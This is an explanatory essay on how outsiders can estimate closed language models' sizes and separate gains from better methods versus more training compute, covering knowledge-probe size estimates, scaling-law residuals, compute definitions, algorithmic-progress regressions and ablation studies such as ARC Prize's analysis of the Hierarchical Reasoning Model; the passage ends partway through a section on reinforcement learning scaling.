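A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year in its weights. A bigger network has room for more facts like this. In 2026, two studies used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their answers alone.

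Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, chose 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. He gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and asked for the next word. He combined each model's accuracy on all the texts and lengths into one number, *z*, and fitted

size in billions of weights = 41.2 × *e*^(0.62*z*)

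to 19 open-weight models that use all their weights for every token. To test the formula, he left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. All 19 predictions fell within a factor of two of the true size.

The method did much worse on mixture-of-experts models, a design that many leading developers use. Nikolić could give only lower bounds on their size. All 16 bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with no pattern that would let an analyst estimate the true size from them. The bounds for closed models can also miss growth. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 could differ greatly in size, but all three received a bound of 111 billion weights because that was the size of the largest open model they clearly beat.

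Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, including the specialties of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Li used this relationship to estimate a model's size from its accuracy. When he left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends about 3.2-fold in each direction. Estimating compute requires the number of weights used per token, but for mixture-of-experts models, accuracy followed the total number of weights more closely.

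Li's method estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, but the first version of his paper gave 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to 1.5 trillion. In his reply, Li listed other defensible scoring and calibration choices that gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models." The revised paper uses simpler scoring and removes many ambiguous questions, but only two of the open models used for calibration have about 1 trillion weights or more, so its largest estimates are extrapolations.

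Refusals can also lower a model's estimated size. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion weights and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8's greater tendency to say that it doesn't know, which counts as a wrong answer. Extended reasoning has the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 2.3 points on average, enough to make a model look about 40% larger.

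Factual recall is still better than most benchmarks for comparing the sizes of models from different years. For open models of the same size, accuracy on Li's questions barely changed between 2023 and 2026, while scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose by about 2 points a month. A large rise in recall within one family is therefore evidence of a larger network, if the models refuse to answer about equally often. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li interprets this rise as a real increase in size. His main table does not include Astra, and Astra's small gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on a different test, AA-Omniscience, can't be converted into a number of weights.

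Wrong answers can help show whether a developer pretrained a new base model. Models with the same base often produce the same false fact, while independently trained models almost never do. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong about an obscure fact, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. Between consecutive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate was below 10%, which suggests a new or heavily altered base model each time. Some of these comparisons rest on only a dozen or so shared errors. Running the same test on Sol and Astra would give outsiders some evidence on the question Brockman declined to answer.

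### Predicting the score from the older models' curve

Suppose an analyst has an estimate of training compute for both models. The next step is to work out how much the extra compute should have raised the score. When a developer trains a series of models by the same method with more and more compute, performance improves in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. Pretraining error falls smoothly, and over a limited range a broad measure of capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

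*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*.

Here *S* is the capability score, and *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. If the new run used *r* times as much compute as the old one, the residual is

*R* = actual gain − *b* log₁₀ *r*.

A positive residual means the new model did better than the old method would have with the same compute. A better method could explain this, but so could better data, distillation or anything else the analyst has not ruled out.

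Astra's ECI is 4 points higher than Sol's. To see what we could learn from the test about this gain, we will assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points and that Sol used 2 × 10^26 operations. We have to assume both numbers because OpenAI has published neither.

| Astra's training compute | Multiple of Sol's | Predicted gain | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 1.4 points | +2.6 points |
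| 1.7 × 10^27 | 8.5 | 7.4 points | −3.4 points |

Under the lower estimate, most of the gain came from something other than training compute, but under the higher one, Astra did worse than a scaled-up Sol should have. The public facts are therefore not enough to tell whether the residual is positive or negative.

The uncertainty in compute passes into the residual at a fixed rate. If *r* could be wrong by a factor of *k*, the residual could be wrong by *b* log₁₀ *k*, whatever the size of the jump. A fivefold uncertainty is worth 5.6 points in this example, which swamps a gain of 4 points but would matter much less for a gain of 20. If the errors are independent, the analyst can combine them:

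*σ*_R² ≈ *σ*_gain² + *b*² *σ*_log *r*² + (log₁₀ *r*)² *σ*_b².

The three terms are the errors in the measured gain, the compute ratio and the slope. The slope term grows as the new run gets further from the old ones, because the same error in the slope then changes the prediction more.

The calculation uses only the ratio of the two runs' compute, so errors that affect both runs equally cancel out. If OpenAI achieved the same utilization for Sol and Astra, an analyst does not need to know what it was. A developer could also publish the ratio and keep both totals secret, which would help outsiders more than an exact total for the new model alone.

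The slope is harder to get right. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods than older ones, so the slope of a line drawn through a company's past releases includes some of the improvement from methods. This makes the slope too steep and the residual too small. A developer can avoid this by training small models with the old method to measure its curve, though it still has to extrapolate to the size of the new run.

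### GPT-4.5 against GPT-5

A rough estimate of training compute can be enough to rule out a larger training run as the cause, if the new model used less compute than the old one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this was true of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

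Epoch considers it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 used more compute, but gives no total for either model. It infers this from developers' costs and incentives. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

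That shows OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Epoch cites competition and time as reasons it would have chosen to. Reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 is slow, needs many experiments and requires practice data that OpenAI probably did not yet have. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as a disaster.

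The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark, and the cost of GPT-4.5 is a guess based on another company's model. Evidence from other models gives the argument some support. Epoch estimates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat the best of them.

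If Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the scaling law predicts a lower score for GPT-5, so the residual is larger than the actual gain. With the slope from the Astra example, halving the compute should lower the score by 2.4 points, so a gain of 5 points would leave a residual of 7.4. Errors in the compute estimates could change this conclusion only if GPT-5 actually had the larger training run. But the residual includes the effect of longer reasoning at answer time, which GPT-5 could use and GPT-4.5 could not, so it does not isolate the value of a better training method.

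Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits that forecast. Astra is the harder case because OpenAI also credits research across pretraining and reinforcement learning, so compute and methods both changed in ways that would raise the score. The analyst therefore needs to know how much larger the run was. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's parameter count either, so the analyst cannot check this with the formula based on weights and tokens.

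### What counts as training compute

All these estimates assume that people agree on what training compute includes. The differences between definitions were small when models learned almost entirely from pretraining, but they are now large enough to change the answer.

Reinforcement learning does not fit the formula 6*ND*. The model first writes many attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per weight for each token, and then learns from some of them, which takes about six. If the developer keeps one attempt in four and all are the same length, each token the model learns from requires 6*N* operations for the learning and 8*N* for writing the four attempts. An analyst who counts only the learning will therefore miss more than half of the total.

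Synthetic data, like distillation, raises the question of which compute to count. As Epoch notes, a larger model may generate the training text for a smaller one, and an analyst may or may not count the compute used to generate that text or to train the larger model.

Before a final run, researchers also use compute to train many smaller models to find out what works, and many of these attempts fail. Epoch estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's spending and projections, that the company's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks that, counting these experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

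The table shows how much the residual can change with the definition. In this invented example, the new model gained 4 points, and a tenfold increase in compute again adds 8 points. The old model used 100 units of compute for pretraining, 1 for reinforcement learning and 300 for experiments. The new one used 100 for pretraining, 100 for reinforcement learning, 40 for synthetic data and 900 for experiments.

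| What the analyst counts | Old model | New model | Ratio | Predicted gain | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Also reinforcement learning | 101 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Also synthetic data | 101 | 240 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Also experiments | 401 | 1,140 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Compute explains none of the gain or nearly all of it, depending on how training compute is defined. The example uses the same slope throughout for simplicity, but an analyst who changes the definition has to recalculate the totals for all the older models and fit a new curve. How much an operation helps also depends on what it is used for. When reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, Epoch estimated that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost.

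Whether to count the compute used in failed experiments depends on the question. A forecast of how soon a rival could catch up should leave it out if the rival already knows the method and has the data, because the rival then needs only enough compute for the final run. An estimate of the compute needed to reach the new score for the first time should include it, because the developer found the better method through those experiments. Including it attributes some of the apparent gain from methods to research compute instead.

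OpenAI's description of Astra's run leaves these choices open. Axios reports that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI, and the total may or may not include their compute. Brockman told Stratechery that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. If OpenAI counts that work as part of the run, the compute available for raising benchmark scores grew by less than the size of the run suggests.

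## Can statistics separate better methods from more compute?

To calculate the residual for one pair of models, an analyst has to know how much a tenfold increase in compute usually adds to the score. Researchers estimate this from many models at once with a regression, which fits an outcome to several possible causes together. The common form adds a term for the release date to the scaling law:

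*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C* + *gt* + error,

where *t* is the date in years. As before, *b* is the gain from ten times more compute, and *g* is the yearly gain at a given amount of compute. Most researchers credit *g* to better methods. If *b* is 8 points and *g* is 4, a year of progress is worth as much as 10^(4/8), or about 3.2 times, more compute.

Compute has grown along with the date, which makes *b* and *g* hard to tell apart. If every developer had quadrupled its compute each year, log₁₀ *C* would have risen by 0.6 a year and scores by 0.6*b* + *g*. More data would let us estimate this sum more precisely, but not *b* or *g* separately. The regression can separate them only because some models are unusually large or small for their date. Many recent small models learned from larger ones, so they are an atypical group for estimating the value of methods in general.

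*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much AI models speed up consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and compared the gain over time with the gain from training compute alone. Compute accounted for 56% of the time saved, and the study credits the other 44% to algorithms. It likens this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labor or capital. The remainder also includes users getting better at working with the models, which is not an improvement in algorithms.

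### The long-run estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their main equation is

*L* = (*A*/*N*^*α*) *e*^(−*p*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^*β*) *e*^(−*q*(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

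Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *Y* the date. Without the two exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law. The exponentials make each weight and token count for more every year, at rates *p*/*α* and *q*/*β*. Because compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the sum of those rates is the yearly growth in effective compute from better methods.

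The team tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. By extrapolating, they estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over ten years, the gain would be about 340-fold at 14.3 months and about 100 million-fold at 4.5 months.

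Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among the factors behind it. With four factors, each one's Shapley value is its average contribution over all 24 possible orders of adding them.

| From | To | Larger network and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-2 (2019) | 75% | 25% |
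| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

Recurrent networks, including the LSTM, are older designs that read a text one piece at a time. Overall, compute and data account for 60% to 95% of the gains and methods for 5% to 40%. But in the extrapolation, methods supply 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. These results from the same research differ partly because the Shapley split divides a fall in prediction error, which doesn't change in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A percentage "due to methods" is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the unit.

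The team considered its approach unsuitable for judging single innovations or short periods. It tried to measure only one innovation, the Transformer, and estimated a gain equal to 7.2 times more compute. The 95% interval was wide, from 3.3 to 45.7, even though the Transformer was the most important design change of the period and the data included over 100 models on each side of it.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much to spend after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with excellent methods may beat its rivals with a small run and stop there. Small runs then look almost as good as large ones, so the regression undervalues compute and overvalues the date. If the developers with the best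 methods also have the most data, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, the regression estimated a true gain of 45% a year as 93% when the correlation between data and unobserved method quality was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the fit by Ho and colleagues gives the date too much weight. Controlled training runs give an exponent *β* of about 0.37, while the fit gives about 0.04. Since the estimated rate is *q*/*β*, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that it could be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the required compute would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. The two exponents could differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models, and Whitfill doesn't insist on the figure. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the paper's joint first author, has since called the objection potentially devastating.

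### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, let developers differ. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. They fitted

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*.

The left side is the log-odds of the score *y*, after a correction for guessing. Training compute, *c*, is calculated as 6*ND*. All models of one period share the advantage *δ*. A developer's lasting advantage, which the paper calls "secret sauce", is *ν*, and *ε* is the remainder specific to each model. An advantage of *δ* has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^(*δ*/*β*), and the same conversion applies to *ν* and *ε*.

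The slope *β* is 0.79, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, matched models from the first while using 7.5 times less compute. That averages to a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, but the coefficients do not support a steady rate. The shared advantage was 0.70 in the middle period and 0.69 in the last, so the whole gain had arrived by mid-2024.

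The developer effects are large and a little strange. DeepSeek comes out 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times, even though DeepSeek has a strong reputation for efficient engineering. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, trained heavily on synthetic data, so the ranking makes more sense as a measure of everything that raises an MMLU-Pro score with little compute than as a measure of algorithms. Models from the same developer also vary widely. After adjustments for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

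Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, while compute, period and developer together leave 47% unexplained. The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance, applies only to the frontier. It comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, OpenAI's advantage over Meta +0.3, and the model-specific remainder −1.3. On these figures, compute alone more than accounts for the gain, and GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected for its size.

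That result depends on a guess about GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues took the network size and token count from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. These imply 10^27.6 operations, about 5,000 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI instead estimated the hardware behind GPT-4.5, using satellite images of the data center among other evidence, at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization this gives

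40,000 × 10^15 per second × 90 days × 40% ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

100,000 × 10^15 per second × 165 days × 40% ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 operations.

Compute would then have grown roughly 150- to 700-fold since Llama 2 70B. With the slope unchanged, compute accounts for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about 70% to 90%. The model-specific shortfall shrinks from 1.3 to between 0.1 and 0.7. Much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may therefore be an error in its estimated compute.

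The paper includes a rerun of the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. The best model in that set is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its size and data. Compute accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 log-odds rise from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. The 1.8 total is calculated from the two models' scores; the paper's table gives 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison. Compute therefore still explains about four-fifths of the gain, and the evidence for this estimate is much better.

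The slope also changes with size, which is a harder problem. Among models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 for the half with less training compute and 0.47 for the half with more. If 0.47 is right at the frontier, compute accounts for only about 40% to 50% of the gain, based on Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5. The two corrections may overlap, though, because overstating the compute of the largest models would flatten their slope.

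The data also end in March 2025. The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the team had no figures for their inference compute. Adding them made frontier progress appear somewhat less dependent on scale. The formula 6*ND* misses most of the compute used for reinforcement learning, so applying it to a model from 2026 would undercount compute and attribute the gains from the missing compute to better methods.

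### A worked example

Suppose a developer's old model scores 60% on a test like MMLU-Pro and its new one scores 75%. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1.5 to 3, so the log-odds rise by ln 2, or 0.69. With a slope of 0.79, this equals

10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times the effective compute.

If the new run was 3 times as large as the old one, a factor of 2.5 remains for other causes. But an outsider might know only that the new run was between 1 and 9 times as large, which leaves a factor between 0.8 and 7.5. A factor below 1 would mean that the new model used its compute less efficiently than the old one, so the outsider can't tell whether the algorithmic gain was positive or negative.

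The choice of slope matters about as much as the size of the run.

| Models used for the slope | Slope | Effective compute | Remainder, run 3 times larger | Remainder, run 1 to 9 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major developers, smaller half | 1.10 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.3 to 0.5 |
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 to 0.8 |
| Major developers, larger half | 0.47 | 30 | 10 | 30 to 3.4 |

The slope for larger models is the natural choice for a frontier model, and it would make the remainder positive even for a run nine times larger. But the answer would then depend on the least certain number in the calculation, because that slope comes from 61 models, some with guessed compute.

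### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Errors in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Length of task that models can complete | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | ECI scores and training compute | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
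| MIRI | Least compute used to reach a given score | 16- to 60-fold |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a version of the residual formula that divides the yearly growth in METR's time horizon by the effect of compute on that horizon, then subtracts the yearly growth in compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to keep differences in method from affecting the slope by estimating it only from model families trained with the same recipe. Very few models qualify, and most of the uncertainty in their results comes from the slope.

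The highest estimates measure something different, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, takes each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Taking other evidence into account, the author's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

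Catching up is easier than going first because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is reachable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. A 60-fold saving for followers does not imply that the leader could have used the same methods to get 60 times as far.

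The trend lines also depend heavily on which models are used to draw them. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that a line through those two models implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. Picking the model that used the least compute at each performance level also favors models whose compute has been underestimated. As developers release more models, the lowest compute at each level will tend to fall by luck alone, because efficiency varies widely even within one company.

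Estimates of a few-fold a year are more relevant to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold. On a log scale, better methods then account for 30% to 53% of the yearly growth in effective compute. Even this range is too wide to show whether compute clearly dominates.

### What the residual contains

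Anson Ho suspects that most algorithmic progress is really better data, drawing on a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Llama 2, which has nearly the same design but performs far worse. He attributes the difference mostly to training data. Qwen3's data includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages. He likens the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to parents preparing a child for one exam since birth. He also notes that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenues of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he can tell, from AI developers.

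Millidge bases this judgment on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a discussion of his post, one commenter notes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces a 6,930-fold gain, out of a total of 22,000-fold, to specific changes other than data. The commenter concludes that data accounts for at most a factor of 3.

A coauthor of that paper replied that the paper makes no such claim about data. Its figures measure errors in predicting text, and the link between those errors and performance on useful tasks is poorly understood. This removes much of the conflict. Training on exam-style mathematics improves a model's predictions of Wikipedia articles only slightly but can raise its benchmark scores a lot. Data could therefore account for most of a jump on a mathematics test even if it contributed little to the 22,000-fold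 gain.

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to settle the question. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment. The researchers took one open training recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

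The researchers consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding separate effects for recipe and data explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures fit that less well. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe and newest data together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so multiplying the separate gains overstates the total about threefold. The scores are averages over ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the runs used less than a ten-millionth of GPT-4.5's compute. The researchers expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, and note that many design improvements mainly make large runs possible.

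*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly splits a real cost saving into several factors. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 at about a 600th of the original cost. The essay suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the chips and 8 for better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, by someone who has never trained a language model, but they show how a single ratio can hide several causes.

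The essay also describes how one improvement can be counted twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilization falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. Inside the company, this looks like a 1.5-fold gain from better software. An outsider sees only a larger run at the usual utilization and has already counted it as more compute.

Gains from distillation end up in the residual because analysts usually leave out the teacher model's compute. In one comparison, Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute required fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The paper's figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 operations, is enough to train 4 billion weights on only about 100 billion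 tokens, so it must exclude the larger model's training.

The residual, meaning the improvement that compute doesn't explain, also includes the effect of preparing models for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used practice questions to remove an advantage of this kind that newer models had. Without that experiment, an analyst would have called the advantage algorithmic progress.

### From an average to one jump

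An average rate of improvement gives a baseline. If methods improve efficiency 3-fold a year, two models released six months apart should differ by a factor of about 1.7 for that reason alone, so the remainder of 2.5 in the worked example would be somewhat more than ordinary progress. At 10-fold a year, Anson Ho's best guess, the expected factor is 3.2, and the same remainder is a little less than expected. Whether the remainder needs further explanation therefore depends on which of these two credible estimates is used.

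The scatter around the average is a bigger obstacle. If the model-specific effects that Mertens and colleagues found follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles means that a single model typically departs from its developer's average by a factor of about 4.3. Two models that one company trained in the same period with the same compute would typically differ by a factor of about 7.8, slightly more than the 7.5-fold gain in the example. Flagship models probably vary less, since the data include specialized and experimental models, but nobody has measured by how much.

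An outsider can use these regressions to reject extreme explanations. If a score implies 1,000 times more effective compute and the run's actual compute could have grown at most tenfold, compute alone is a poor explanation, whichever slope is right. But if the gain is about the size that usually separates two generations, an outsider can't identify the cause from the regression. A developer could narrow the range considerably by fitting the equation to its own models, with exact compute for every run and the same data recipe throughout.

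## What can controlled experiments show that statistics cannot?

Methods and compute are hard to separate in a regression because developers choose both and usually change both at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers change only one. They train one model with the old method and another with the new, give both the same data and number of operations, and test them in the same harness. Any difference in score larger than chance would explain must then come from the method. In an ablation, researchers instead start with a finished system, remove or replace one component, and measure how far the score falls.

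### Designing the comparison

One run of each method is not enough to compare them, because even two runs of the same method score differently by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. With four runs of each method, it falls to 1.4. Researchers rarely repeat the largest runs, so they measure this variation on small ones and hope it is no greater at full size.

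Both methods also need equally careful tuning, because training settings that suit one method can make another perform badly. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Published advice for LSTMs recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but their LSTM had a lower prediction error without it (5.9 instead of 6.5). Following the advice would have exaggerated the Transformer's advantage. Reinforcement learning needs a further control, such as a run with random rewards, because some of the gain may occur regardless of what is rewarded.

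Finally, researchers should repeat the comparison at several sizes. Suppose the old method gains 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method scores 2 points higher at every size, its scaling curve is parallel to the old one, and the old method needs 10^(2/8), or about 1.8, times as much compute to match it. Epoch AI contrasts this parallel shift with a change of slope, which would occur if another method gained 9 points per tenfold increase and matched the old one at 10^20 operations.

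| Training compute | Lead of the steeper method | Compute the old method needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 points | 1.0 times as much |
| 10^23 | 3 points | 2.4 times as much |
| 10^26 | 6 points | 5.6 times as much |

A researcher who tested the steeper method only at 10^20 operations would conclude that it was useless.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Ablations can show that a new system works for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The model had only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples, with no pretraining on text. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini scored 34.5% at high reasoning effort.

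Wang and his colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, credited a design inspired by the brain. A fast module works on details for several steps, then a slow module updates the overall plan and restarts the fast one. An outer loop around both modules feeds the model's result back in to refine its answer, and the model determines when to stop.

The company released its code, so ARC Prize could test this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize first checked the score and got 32% on its semi-private puzzles, down from about 41% on the public ones. It considered this drop on the high side of normal, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. A model that had only fitted the public set would probably have scored 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

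ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of the original |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score roughly doubled |
| Training only on the puzzles used in the evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |
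| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little, and the outer loop contributed a great deal. On 400 puzzles, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the hierarchical design's 5-point advantage could partly be luck. The 5 points also seem to overstate the hierarchy's contribution, because ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer and the hierarchical model used more compute despite having the same number of weights.

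Refinement could have helped by giving the model more compute when it answered or by making training more effective. To separate these effects, ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one when it answered. It scored over 15 points higher than a model that had used a single pass in both training and testing. Since both models used the same inference compute, the gain must have come from training. The better method may still not explain all of it, because extra passes also use more compute per training example. To check, ARC Prize would have needed to train the single-pass model for longer, until it had used the same total compute.

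Training on the evaluation puzzles wasn't cheating, because the model learned from the few solved examples that come with each ARC puzzle and didn't see the answers it had to produce. But the ablation showed that most of the score came from fitting the model to the particular puzzles in the test, so the score is weaker evidence of general reasoning than the announcement suggested.

A later system supported ARC Prize's diagnosis. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in *ARC Prize 2025*, drops the two-module hierarchy but keeps the repeated refinement. It has only 7 million weights and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 samples raised accuracy by 10.75 points over a single pass, so some of that score comes from inference compute.

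The same analysis shows how an ablation can mislead. The model receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the label with a blank or random one. That doesn't mean the label accounts for the whole score, because removing any other indispensable part would also reduce accuracy to zero. The losses from separate ablations can therefore add up to far more than the total score, so they don't measure each part's share of it.

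### A better recipe or a longer run

A reinforcement learning run keeps improving the model for a while and then levels off. If a new model scores higher than the old one, its developer may have found a better recipe or just trained for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated these possibilities by fitting a curve to each run:

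*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

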